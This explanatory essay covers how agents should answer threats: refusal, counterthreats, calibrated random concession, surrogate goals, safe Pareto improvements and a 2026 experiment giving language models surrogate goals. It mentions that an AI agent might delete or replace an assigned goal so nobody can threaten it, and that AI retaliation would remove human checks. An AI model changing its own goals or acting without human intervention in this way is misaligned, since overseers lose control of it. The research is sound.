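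The argument also needs a way to tell threats from offers. In Alexander's post, Yudkowsky suggests asking whether someone would still do the harmful thing if the target could not respond, like a rock. Alice would not spend $500 to destroy a rock's money, so she is making a threat. The bystander who will rescue a child only for $1,000 would also walk past if nobody could pay, so that is an offer. The test sets the default at what each side would do if the other could not respond. Yudkowsky admits that the concept is "not theoretically solid" and that threats can make sense against agents who are bad at decision theory.

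### The fatal threat

The main objection to never giving in is that the target may eventually meet someone who carries out a catastrophic threat. The philosopher Derek Parfit developed an example in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people are stranded on an island, and neither can deceive the other. One becomes disposed always to carry out threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to explode a bomb. The other becomes disposed to ignore all threats, which is the only way to stay free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up over a coconut.

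Parfit agrees that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but he denies that it is rational to ignore this one, because handing over a coconut is better than dying. He was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that if a disposition is worth having, it is rational to act on it. Gauthier at first accepted that the target should keep the coconut and die. He later said that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better.

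Parfit then changed the example. In the new version, ignoring threats had earlier saved the target's life, so acquiring the disposition to ignore them was still worthwhile overall, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised view implies that the target should ignore a threat and die over a coconut minutes before being freed. Parfit thinks Gauthier could avoid this conclusion only by saying that a disposition must be worth having at the moment of acting. But that would undermine Gauthier's case for keeping promises, because it is sometimes better to lose one's trustworthiness just long enough to break a promise.

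In another of Parfit's examples, adapted from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber sees that threats have become useless. Taking the drug is sensible, but under its influence the man irrationally burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Parfit argues that a disposition can protect someone even though the acts it produces are irrational.

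Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that Parfit judges the refusal only in the unlucky case where deterrence has failed, and that a target who hands over coconuts would have faced many more threats. Philosophers have not settled this. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a journal, published his report to explain why he thinks the theory is wrong, and *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the wider debate as an impasse.

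The dispute matters less to someone who can choose a policy in advance and stick to it. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that followers of causal decision theory would pay for a way to bind themselves to refuse. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that such agents can commit themselves to resist exploitation without adopting a new theory. Yudkowsky insists that his own theory involves no commitment, because it simply recommends refusing. Either way, threateners may also commit themselves, without first checking how the target will respond.

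Parfit's example still shows how much harm refusal can do when it fails to deter a threat. Bob might try to limit his losses by paying only threateners who are clearly undeterred. If five of the 100 are undeterred, refusing everyone costs $50,000 and paying just those five costs $5,000. But this rewards people for seeming undeterred. If more than 45 of the others learn to seem undeterred too, the exception costs more than refusing everyone. The exception is safer when the signs are hard to fake, for instance if the threatener has already destroyed something valuable of their own.

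Without reliable signs of who would be deterred, the target has to decide using the break-even share. Functional decision theory implies, as its critics also argue, that giving in can be better than refusing when the threatened harm is very large compared with the demand. The remaining option is to increase the number of people who can be deterred.

### Counterthreats

Bob can do this by threatening to retaliate. Baumann gives him a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own, which raises her execution cost to $2,500 and the deterrence threshold to five sevenths. But if Alice carries out her threat anyway and Bob retaliates, he loses $11,000 instead of $10,000. Baumann assumes that Bob can go into debt. Bob would then lose $4.40 for every dollar Alice loses, down from $20 without the button.

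The counterthreat can deter people who don't believe that Bob will refuse. Someone who thinks Bob pays 60% of the time expects to gain $400 by threatening him if he has no button, but to lose $400 if he has one. Someone who thinks Bob pays 80% of the time expects to gain $300 even if he has the button, so it doesn't deter them.

Suppose 12 of the 100 threateners would be undeterred by refusal alone. Refusing them costs Bob $120,000, more than the $100,000 he would lose by always paying. If the button deters four of the 12, the remaining eight cost him $88,000, and refusing is cheaper than always paying. If it deters none, he loses $132,000. The button has to deter at least three for refusing to be cheaper.

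Bob's counterthreat has the same credibility problem as Alice's threat. Once she has destroyed his money, pressing his button costs him another $1,000 without recovering what he lost. Baumann thinks people find it psychologically easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. This seems plausible, since anger can make people willing to give up money for revenge.

Counterthreats can also look like the threats they are meant to deter. Bob could use his button to demand $1,000 from Alice, who would rather pay that than lose $2,000. If she sees him installing it, she cannot tell whether he plans to defend himself or extort her. Baumann warns of this, and adds that a willingness to retaliate may escalate a conflict and leave both sides much worse off.

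Bob's counterthreat still counts as a threat by Yudkowsky's test, so perhaps Alice should ignore it. If she were a machine that always pressed her button after a refusal, Bob would gain nothing by pressing his. He prepares to retaliate only because he expects her to respond. One reply is that the counterthreat harms Alice only if she first does something she would never do to a rock, whereas her threat harms someone who was leaving her alone. But this distinction relies on both sides agreeing about who acted first, which they often don't in a long quarrel.

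Baumann suggests some less provocative preparations. Potential targets can promise to defend one another. They can hold less of their wealth in money and more in forms that threateners cannot use, such as knowledge. They can also be valuable trading partners, so that a threatener would lose future trade by threatening them.

### Punishing the threat itself

Bob could instead punish any threat, even if Alice backs down or he has paid her. This can deter her when punishing her only for carrying out a threat cannot. If Alice is sure that Bob will pay, she never expects to press her button, so she has no reason to fear a punishment for pressing it. But if she were sure to be fined $2,000 for making the threat, she would lose more than the $1,000 she demands, even if Bob always paid.

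Alice could respond by demanding $3,000, so the punishment has to increase with the largest demand a target would meet. It also has to account for her chance of escaping. If Alice thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the punishment must exceed $10,000 to deter a demand of $1,000. And if the punishment is the same whether or not she presses the button, it gives her no reason to back down once she has made the threat. A heavier penalty for carrying out the threat would give her one.

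Bob would lose $1,000 each time he punished someone with his own button, and most of the benefit might go to other people. Criminal law avoids much of this problem by spreading the cost over taxpayers and having police and courts do the punishing, since they will face more cases and have a reputation to keep. Laws against blackmail generally punish the demand, whether or not the victim pays. Baumann's *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that illegality is plausibly the most important thing preventing extortion today. Baumann asks how future societies could keep punishment effective if powerful AI systems make threats, and whether institutions could block payments made under duress. He also leaves open how well a commitment never to concede would work against extortion on its own.

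Legal punishment works less well between states, or against criminals no court can reach, so targets of such threats may want to automate retaliation to make it more believable. Hammond and colleagues warn that letting AI agents retaliate removes human judgement where a mistake could be disastrous, as when a nuclear submarine's warning system falsely detects an attack. They add that a commitment to retaliate may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, which gives governments a reason to remove the human check that would catch the mistake.

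## The case for giving in only some of the time

Bob can also decide at random whether to pay each threatener, at a rate he fixes in advance. If he pays 30% of the time, which is below the deterrence threshold, Alice leaves him alone, just as she would if he never paid. But if someone threatens him anyway, paying at random gives him a 30% chance of losing $1,000 instead of $10,000.

Calibrated refusal means conceding to a threat with a probability just low enough that the threatener does not expect to gain by making it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed it for disputes over how to divide a gain, and Mikhail Samin later extended it to threats in general.

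### The rule

Yudkowsky's version uses the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who accepts any offer is unlikely to get more than $1. But one who rejects every offer below $5 gets nothing from a proposer who offers $4.99 and honestly believes it is fair.

Arbital's *Ultimatum Game* describes Yudkowsky's middle course. A responder who considers $5 fair always accepts $5 or more, and accepts lower offers just rarely enough that the proposer gains nothing by making them. A proposer who offers $4 keeps $6 if the responder accepts, so the responder accepts slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then expects slightly less than $5. Arbital's formula for an offer of *x* dollars is

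*p* = (5 / (10 − *x*))^1.01.

The exponent makes the proposer's expected gain slope gently downwards, from $5 for a fair offer to about $4.97 for an offer of $1.

The same reasoning covers threats. Suppose the threatener would get *b* without threatening, gets *D* if the target concedes and loses *c* if the target refuses. Threatening pays only if *qD* − (1 − *q*)*c* is greater than *b*, so the target should concede with a probability just below

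(*b* + *c*) / (*D* + *c*).

When *b* is zero, this is the deterrence threshold from Alice and Bob's game. In the ultimatum game, *b* is the fair $5, and *c* is zero because a rejected proposer loses only the deal.

Samin applies the rule to Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If neither swerves, each gets −100. If one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Samin takes the fair outcome to be a coin toss to decide who swerves, which gives each driver 2 on average. If one driver instead commits to holding course, the other should swerve about 97% of the time.

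| Game | *b* | *D* | *c* | Concede just under | Target expects, if challenged anyway | Target gets by always refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, offer of $4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5/6 | about $3.30 | $0 |
| Chicken | 2 | 5 | 100 | 102/105 | about −4 | −100 |
| Alice and Bob | 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1/3 | about −$7,000 | −$10,000 |

The rule also removes the incentive to raise demands, which was the main weakness of always paying. Bob pays just under a third of the time if Alice asks for $1,000 and less than 10% of the time if she asks for $4,500, so she expects to lose money either way.

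### How much the rule saves

The savings in the table vary a lot. The driver in Chicken avoids nearly all the crashes that a policy of never swerving would cause, while Bob still expects to lose 70% of his money. When *b* is zero and the harm is *H*, a target who concedes at the limit expects to lose

*D*(*H* + *c*) / (*D* + *c*)

to a threatener who ignores the policy. If Alice's demand stays at $1,000 and only her execution cost changes, Bob's position changes as follows.

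| Cost to Alice of pressing the button | Bob pays just under | Bob's expected loss if she threatens anyway |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1% | $9,911 |
| $100 | 9% | $9,182 |
| $500 | 33% | $7,000 |
| $1,000 | 50% | $5,500 |
| $9,000 | 90% | $1,900 |

Calibrated refusal saves the target a great deal only when the threatener would lose a lot by carrying out the threat. If that loss, *c*, is large compared with the demand, the target's expected loss is roughly the demand multiplied by 1 + *H*/*c*, where *H* is the harm the threat would do to the target. Criminals who have encrypted a company's files lose almost nothing by leaving them encrypted, so the rule amounts to never paying them and saves the company very little.

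Occasional refusal is enough to deter threats in some of the cases that are most awkward for absolute refusal. In Parfit's story, a man threatens to blow up himself and another islander over a coconut. If he values his life at ten million coconuts, the other islander needs to refuse only about once in ten million times to make the threat not worthwhile. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer demands $1,000, and publication would cost her $1 million, so the target needs to refuse only about one letter in a thousand. If a letter arrives, the target expects to lose about $2,000, while an agent that always refuses would lose $1 million.

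These savings come with a thin margin of safety. Alice expects to lose $500 by threatening someone who never pays but only $50 by threatening someone who pays 30% of the time, so a small misjudgement can make the second threat look profitable. Other people's willingness to pay can also make it profitable. If Alice threatens a thousand targets she cannot tell apart, she needs more than 333 who always pay to make a profit when the rest never pay, but only 48 when the rest pay 30% of the time.

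Arbital makes the same point about the ultimatum game. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with 70% probability, which makes the offer worth an average of $4.90 to the proposer, but some "doves" accept it 90% of the time, which makes it worth $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, the proposer earns more on average by offering everyone $3 than by offering a fair $5. Responders can fix this by refusing more often than the formula requires, but they give up some of the savings.

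People already seem to accept unfair offers only some of the time. In one experiment that Arbital cites, responders accepted 79% of $4 offers, 45% of $3 offers and 20% of $1 offers. A proposer who offered $1 would therefore make only $1.80 on average, far below the $4.97 that Yudkowsky's formula would allow. Arbital suggests that this harshness could make sense in a population with enough doves. But participants who did well on a test of careful reasoning accepted about 92% of $4 offers. That gave the proposer $5.52 on average, more than a fair offer would have brought, so a proposer who knew this would have offered them less than half.

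### Guessing the threatener's payoffs

To apply the rule, Bob has to know what Alice would lose by pressing the button. If he believes it would cost her $500, he will pay a third of the time. But if it would actually cost her $300, the limit is 23%, and paying a third of the time makes it profitable to threaten him.

Alice also has a reason to mislead Bob. If she convinces him that pressing the button would cost her $4,500, his limit rises to 82%. If he then pays 80% of the time, she expects to gain $700, because her real cost is still $500. Threateners usually want a threat to look cheap to carry out, because that makes it believable. But a threatener who can visibly bind herself to carry it out will be believed anyway, so she can pretend that it would ruin her.

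When Bob is unsure of Alice's execution cost, his safest response is to assume the lowest figure he thinks plausible, and to refuse outright if he has no idea. This avoids encouraging threats but makes calibrated refusal less useful. If her cost could be anywhere from $100 to $900, he should pay no more than 9% of the time. When Alice makes the threat anyway, this saves him about $800 on average compared with always refusing. He would save $3,000 on average if he knew her cost was $500, because he could safely pay more often.

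The size of the demand can be uncertain too, as when one country quietly takes more of a shared fishery than it admits. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models a claimant who claims resources and a responder who observes the claim imperfectly. Conflict sometimes occurs even though both sides know each other's preferences, and noisier observations make it more likely. If they play repeatedly, the responder can deter aggressive claims as long as both sides see the same evidence, but deterrence may be impossible if the evidence is private. This suggests that a target who refuses based on an estimate of the demand should publish the estimate, even though a threatener could then learn how to manipulate it.

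### Disagreement about what is fair

For Bob, *b* is zero because he owes Alice nothing. In ordinary bargaining, *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out, two parties can disagree about what outcome is fair even when they know all the payoffs. One may favour the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, while the other favours the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

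Suppose two people are dividing $10 and the second cannot take more than $6. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first $6.25 and the second $3.75. If the first proposes the Kalai–Smorodinsky split and the second thinks $5 is fair, then under calibrated refusal the second rejects the offer slightly more than one time in five, even though neither is trying to exploit the other.

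Ideas of fairness also vary between communities. In the ultimatum experiments in CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas*, almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, and the results suggested that their attitudes to unfairness differed from those of another group.

Random refusal handles such disagreements better than a fixed cut-off, which would reject every one of these deals. But an agreement is more likely to fail when it has many parts that are decided separately. If ten points each have a five-in-six chance of acceptance, all ten succeed only 16% of the time. Negotiators can avoid this by settling everything with one roll, provided they can agree on the value of the whole package.

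A negotiator could also accept a worse deal instead of risking no deal. Yudkowsky suggested this in 2013 in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose you think a fair outcome is 12 points each, while the other side thinks it is 11 for you and 13 for them. With no deal, both get 8. If you accept 11 and 13, you reward them for having a self-serving idea of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for you and 11 for them, because they get less than the 12 you would willingly have given them. Each side prepares a list of outcomes that become steadily less fair to itself and slightly worse for the other side, and they settle where the lists meet.

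Stuart Armstrong replied with a version that has smaller losses, in which each side receives what the other considers its fair share. In this example you get 11 and they get 12, one point more for each. The weakness is that each side's stated estimate determines only the other's payoff, so you could threaten to lower your estimate of their fair share without losing any points yourself. The small losses in Yudkowsky's version discourage this.

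Some waste is probably unavoidable. Arbital reports that Armstrong had proved that if a bargaining method gives the parties no incentive to misrepresent what they want, it cannot always reach an outcome that nobody could improve on without hurting someone else. Yudkowsky's proposal was meant to waste as little as possible. *Cooperative Oracles* later formalised it by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which the player does not feel exploited.

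Lists of intermediate outcomes help only if there are any. Alice's button destroys everything or nothing, so Bob has to randomise whether he gives in. A party may also refuse to take part in the procedure. If Alice expects Bob to give way in an ordinary dispute, she may worry that making disagreement less harmful would encourage him to demand more. Bob could promise not to, but he would have to prove how much he would have demanded without the procedure.

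*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) tested a more flexible approach with AI agents. In one game, two players repeatedly choose between two options. If both choose the first, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose the second, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. A reasonable designer could prefer the first option for its higher total or the second for its more equal split.

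Agents trained separately usually cooperated in games with only one obvious cooperative outcome. In games with several, like this one, they did much worse when they had been trained to follow different ideas of fairness. The researchers then gave each agent a set of acceptable principles of fairness and had it switch between these at random when its partner seemed to be following a different one. Cooperation improved considerably, and in this game it failed only when the two agents had no acceptable principle in common.

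An agent willing to follow either of two fairness principles will follow its partner's favourite if the partner accepts only that one. Stastny and colleagues describe a trade-off between avoiding breakdowns and avoiding exploitation. Calibrated refusal reduces exploitation by making stubbornness unprofitable, but it causes some breakdowns. An agent that revises its idea of fairness whenever others reject its offers would have fewer breakdowns, but others could then shift that idea by rejecting more offers.

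### Proving that the choice is random

Once Alice has committed herself, Bob saves $9,000 by paying, so he will be tempted to say that the dice came up in favor of paying. If nobody can check and he always does this, he actually gives in 100% of the time.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a real case in which an employee of a financial technology company told a manager before an annual review that they would stay with 100% probability after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being placed on an improvement plan. The employee got an average rating, rolled a six on a ten-sided die and stayed. The manager did not watch the roll. The employee had offered to prove that the result wasn't rigged by publishing a hash, a digital fingerprint, of the number that would start a random number generator, but the company didn't think this was necessary.

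Bob could similarly publish the fingerprint of a secret number and have Alice name a number when she made her threat. The two numbers together would determine whether he should pay. The fingerprint would let Alice detect any change to Bob's number, and because his number was secret, she could not choose hers to get the result she wanted.

This would prove what the roll was, but Bob could still pay after a roll that meant he should refuse. To prevent that, he would need to hand control of his money to something he cannot overrule. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* notes that cryptographic systems for making binding commitments already coordinate algorithms with millions to billions of dollars at stake. It also warns that commitment mechanisms have problems with privacy and integrity, and that their users or operators may manipulate them.

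Alice must not learn the result of Bob's random choice before she makes her threat. Otherwise, she would threaten him only when he was going to pay, and would make $1,000 each time. An AI agent is especially exposed to this if someone can copy it along with the source of its random choices and run the copy first.

Randomising can also damage trust. One reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation* thought the tactic had worked only because the employee's colleagues managed financial risk for a living, and that elsewhere it would look like a nasty trick. A government would find it even harder to explain why it let a hostage die because of a dice roll.

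### Second offers

The rule fails most clearly when the proposer can make another offer after a rejection. Suppose a proposer first demands $9 of the $10, then offers an even split if the responder refuses. The responder accepts the first offer just under five times in nine and otherwise accepts the second. On average, the proposer gets about $7.20 and the responder about $2.80. A patient proposer can do better by asking for $9, $8, $7 and $6 in turn before offering an even split, which yields an average of about $8.30 if the responder treats every offer as a new game.

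Alice could use the same trick if she did not have to press the button as soon as Bob refused. If Bob rolls again each time she repeats her demand, she has a 70% chance of being paid within three demands. She would then expect to make more than $500, even if she pressed the button after a third refusal.

The natural fix is to make one roll count for the whole dispute, so that if Bob refuses Alice's first demand, he also refuses every later one. This works against extortion, but in bargaining it means rejecting better offers that people make for good reasons. A buyer may offer more after finding that the alternatives were worse than expected, and both sides lose if the seller cannot reconsider.

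A more lenient version rejects later offers only if they are still unfair. It does not stop a proposer from demanding $9 first and then falling back to $5, because the second offer is fair.

The responder could instead reject all unfair opening offers, explain the rule, and choose at random only when deciding whether to accept the other side's final offer. The responder loses little by doing this if they can recognise a final offer. If they cannot, the proposer can present several offers as final, and a proposer who really can make only one offer gets a deal only if that offer is fair.

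The remaining option is to become less willing to accept even a fair offer after an unfair one. If the responder accepts the opening demand for $9 half the time, it has to reject a later even split at least 80% of the time to keep the proposer's average at or below $5. Both sides lose heavily from these rejections if the first offer was an honest mistake.

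## The case for redirecting threats to a harmless target

If Bob refuses Alice, whether every time or at random, she may still press the button. But he could also try to change what she threatens. If an AI agent acts for him, he can give it an extra goal that he doesn't share, which researchers call a surrogate goal, and hope that Alice threatens that goal instead of his money.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished 2016 work by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. The name "surrogate goals" comes from Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017).

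### How the redirection works

In the earlier business example from Oesterheld and colleagues, Alice threatens Bob with $100 of hostile advertisements. With a surrogate goal, events would go like this:

1. Bob makes his agent treat Alice burning $100 of her own money as exactly as bad as Alice spending $100 on the advertisements.
2. Alice learns about this and believes it.
3. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market. The agent is as likely to concede as if she had threatened to run the advertisements.
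4. If the agent refuses, Alice burns the money. She loses the same $100, but Bob's business is unharmed.

The same approach works for the button that destroys Bob's $10,000. Pressing it costs Alice $500, so Bob's agent could treat Alice burning $500 as just as bad as losing the $10,000. The table shows what each of them can expect if she threatens him and demands $1,000.

| Bob's agent concedes | Alice's expected gain from either threat | Bob's expected loss if she threatens to press the button | Bob's expected loss if she threatens to burn $500 |
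|---|---|---|---|
| never | −$500 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 30% of the time | −$50 | $7,300 | $300 |
| 50% of the time | $250 | $5,500 | $500 |
| 90% of the time | $850 | $1,900 | $900 |
| always | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Alice gains the same amount from either threat, so the deterrence threshold is still one third. Bob's agent also concedes as often as before and hands over as much. Baumann says explicitly that a surrogate goal doesn't prevent an agent from losing resources to extortion, or stop a malicious threatener from using those resources to become more powerful. An agent that always concedes gets no benefit from a surrogate goal.

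The benefit is largest for targets who usually refuse. In the earlier example, people who always refused lost $100,000 because ten threateners were undeterred. If all ten had switched to burning their own money, those people would have lost nothing. But a threatener with a grudge against Bob would probably not switch, because hurting him is part of what she wants.

Alice loses nothing when Bob adopts a surrogate goal, so she has no reason to punish him for it, though she might punish him for committing to refuse her threats. Oesterheld and colleagues add that Bob doesn't need to work out how strong her bargaining position is. If he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, he would have to guess how much she could have got by threatening him.

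Once Alice is only threatening to burn her own money, Bob will be tempted to tell his agent to ignore her. But if she expects this, she will go back to threatening to press the button. The agent therefore has to keep making real concessions to prevent something harmless. In Baumann's example, the threatened party strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across to exist, and might hand over money to stop someone from making one.

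Yudkowsky, who had a similar idea independently, argued that such an agent would not want to keep its new goal. It now cares about the sphere, so it has reason to protect the sphere with another surrogate goal, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to not changing its goals again, but admits it isn't clear how to implement this.

### Getting Alice to change targets

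If Bob's agent treats both threats alike, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bob could give her a reason by making the agent less likely to concede when she threatens to press the button. But if she ignores the surrogate goal anyway, perhaps through incompetence, the agent will then refuse more of the threats that can hurt him.

Bob could instead give Alice a discount on harmless threats. Under a policy the Center on Long-Term Risk describes, he would be as likely to concede to a harmless threat as to a real one that would cost her slightly more to carry out. If threatening to burn $450 works as well as threatening to press a button that costs her $500, Alice will prefer the first threat. The discount makes threats slightly more attractive, since it lowers the deterrence threshold from 33% to 31%.

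A small discount may not be enough if Alice knows something about her costs that Bob doesn't. Baumann (2019) modelled this problem in *Surrogate goals and private information*, using costs such as damage to the threatener's reputation.

Suppose pressing the button costs some threateners $300 and others $500, and only they know which. Bob's agent concedes 30% of the time. The threateners with the $300 cost expect to gain $90 by threatening to press the button, so they won't switch to threatening to burn money if they would have to burn $500. If the agent accepts $300 as equivalent, they are indifferent between the two threats, and if it accepts slightly less, they prefer the threat to burn money. Bob then loses an average of $300 to each of them instead of $7,300. But the threateners with the $500 cost, who would have left him alone, can now profit from a threat too, and each of them also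 costs him $300 on average. Bob still comes out ahead unless there are more than 23 new threats for each one he redirects.

Alice might also make both threats at once, to frighten Bob's agent as much as possible. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate harm with no upper limit, so that someone who wants a bigger threat can promise a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat. The surrogate goal should also be unrelated to the original one. If a target who fears for their life adopts the surrogate goal of preventing murder, a single death threat threatens both goals.

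Alice also has to believe that the agent cares about the surrogate goal. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann argues that this conflicts with the requirement that a surrogate goal not affect what the agent does when nobody is threatening it. People usually learn what others value by watching what they do. Someone who avoids danger, for example, evidently wants to live. But a good surrogate goal gives Alice no such behavior to observe. The agent could prove its sincerity by spending money to prevent platinum spheres, but this is wasteful. Baumann hopes developers can build AI systems whose goals anyone can inspect.

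If Alice doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, she will threaten the original one. As long as the agent still responds to such threats as it used to, Bob is no worse off than before.

A threatener may still prefer a death threat if it frightens more people. A threat to kill someone also frightens their relatives, who may help to pay, whereas a threat to make a platinum sphere frightens only the person with that surrogate goal. The relatives could adopt matching surrogate goals, but Baumann thinks many people would find it hard to coordinate, and some might gain by choosing a different goal.

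Baumann also suggests a more ambitious version in which carrying out the threat would do some good. Alice might threaten to give $100 to Bob's favourite charity, and his agent would treat this as a disaster. Baumann calls this version "particularly brittle". The agent would have to treat something Bob wants as a disaster, without ever trying to prevent it when nobody is making a threat.

### Safe Pareto improvements

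A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) shows how parties can sometimes guarantee one without knowing how they would otherwise have bargained. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves every party at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were.

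In their example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each parliament leaves the decision to a representative whose judgement it trusts more than its own. If both countries raise armies, the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

| | Bobbesia demands the desert | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands the desert | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
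| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If neither country raises an army, rival demands don't lead to war, and each gets a payoff of 1. But an unarmed country gets −5 against an armed one, so each prefers to arm itself whatever the other does.

The parliaments can improve on this by agreeing to instruct both representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were worth −3 to each country. The representatives then face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But if both demand the desert, each country really gets 1 instead of −3.

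Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(Γ) for the outcome when the representatives play a game Γ, and **u** for the true payoffs of the original players. A new game Γ′ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ if

**u**(Π(Γ′)) ≥ **u**(Π(Γ))

for every player, with certainty.

The result assumes that the representatives ignore any option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The parliaments don't need to know how likely war is. In one equilibrium of this game, each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, and war would break out one time in 16. The new instructions would then raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

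Each parliament has to make its instructions conditional on the other's, because otherwise one could send an army against an unarmed neighbour. Bob can adopt a surrogate goal by himself, but it helps him only if Alice chooses to threaten that goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk calls this combination an approximate safe Pareto improvement, because the discount that persuades Alice to switch may also encourage her to demand slightly more.

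Not every game has a safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that deciding whether a game has one is NP-complete under their assumptions, so no known method can decide this quickly for all large games. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several kinds of arrangement on 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Safe Pareto improvements were considerably more common, and worth more, when the players could also commit to burning money or paying each other. Payments helped most but also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use.

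Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to bring in an outside investor. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 points in a crash and gets 3 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The drivers agree to write their choices down instead of driving. They then carry out an outcome worth 6 in total and pay each other so that each ends up with what the written choices would have given them. If both write "hold course", each still ends up with −9, and the remaining 24 goes to an investor who paid for this right in advance. If that would happen one time in 36, the right is worth two thirds of a point, and selling it at that price raises the drivers' combined average from 5⅓ to 6. They have the same reasons to swerve as before, because they lose as much from a crash on paper as from a real one.

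### Whether both sides would agree to it

An arrangement can make everyone better off and still fail because someone holds out for a better deal. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied when each party would want to take part in such an arrangement. In their model, each player submits a computer program that can read the other's code before it acts.

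Suppose two people ask AI assistants to schedule a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get nothing. If each assistant predicts that the other will probably give way, both may insist on their own user's favourite slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues let the programs renegotiate. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original plans. If the result would be wasteful, each proposes an outcome at least as good for both sides. If the proposals match, the programs carry out that outcome, and otherwise they stick to their original plans. The assistants could therefore fall back on the third slot instead of missing the meeting. DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that each player does at least as well by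 using a program that can renegotiate, as long as the players are certain that nobody will punish them for it.

The players could still propose different improvements, which recreates the problem they were trying to solve. To reduce this risk, each program can offer a set of outcomes, which may depend on the other player's program, and a rule picks one from the overlap. An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. The main theorem shows that, under the paper's assumptions, each player is willing to use a program that, if the other does likewise, guarantees each of them at least what they would get in their least preferred efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that guarantee is a payoff of 1 each.

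This works because a player can offer fallback outcomes that are no better for the other side than the efficient outcome it likes least. The other side can't get a better deal by holding out for such a fallback, so offering it doesn't weaken the player's position.

The guarantee's value to Bob depends on how much he could hand over. If he can pay Alice at most $1,000, his least favourite efficient outcome leaves him with $9,000, so the guarantee saves him from ruin. If he can hand over everything, that outcome leaves him with nothing, and the guarantee is worthless to him.

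The theorem also needs strong assumptions:

- The programs can read each other's code exactly and check whether it follows the agreed form.
- The players choose their programs simultaneously and independently.
- Each player is certain that the other won't respond to these fallback offers by bargaining harder.
- Adding outcomes to the overlap that are at least as good for both players never leads the rule to pick something worse for either of them.
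- When two programs seem equally good, players choose the one that accepts more outcomes.

### An experiment with language models

In April 2026 Oesterheld and colleagues published the first experimental test of surrogate goals. They wanted a language model to treat threats to burn money exactly as it treated ordinary threats, without changing its behaviour elsewhere.

The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often the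 model would concede.

The models' original behaviour made this difficult to test. In early trials, some seemed never to concede, so they already treated every threat alike. Even strong models often conceded to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect this is because people in the training data rarely make a threat unless the target has some reason to care. If someone demands $100 and threatens to bake nine very salty loaves otherwise, the reader may assume the loaves matter. To get more varied responses, the researchers told the models to ignore pointless threats and concede to severe, credible ones.

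They then compared four methods:

- A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it did to ordinary ones.
- Three separate prompts asked the model to detect a surrogate threat, rewrite it as the ordinary threat and then respond to the rewritten version.
- The fourth method used the same three prompts, but with a model that the researchers had fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

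The main measure compared how often a model conceded to a surrogate threat after the change with how often it conceded to the matching ordinary threat before the change, and squared the difference. A score of 0.001 means a gap of about three percentage points. The researchers also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat, to check whether the models would start trying to save banknotes in general.

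| Method | How well responses to surrogate threats matched | Approximate change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
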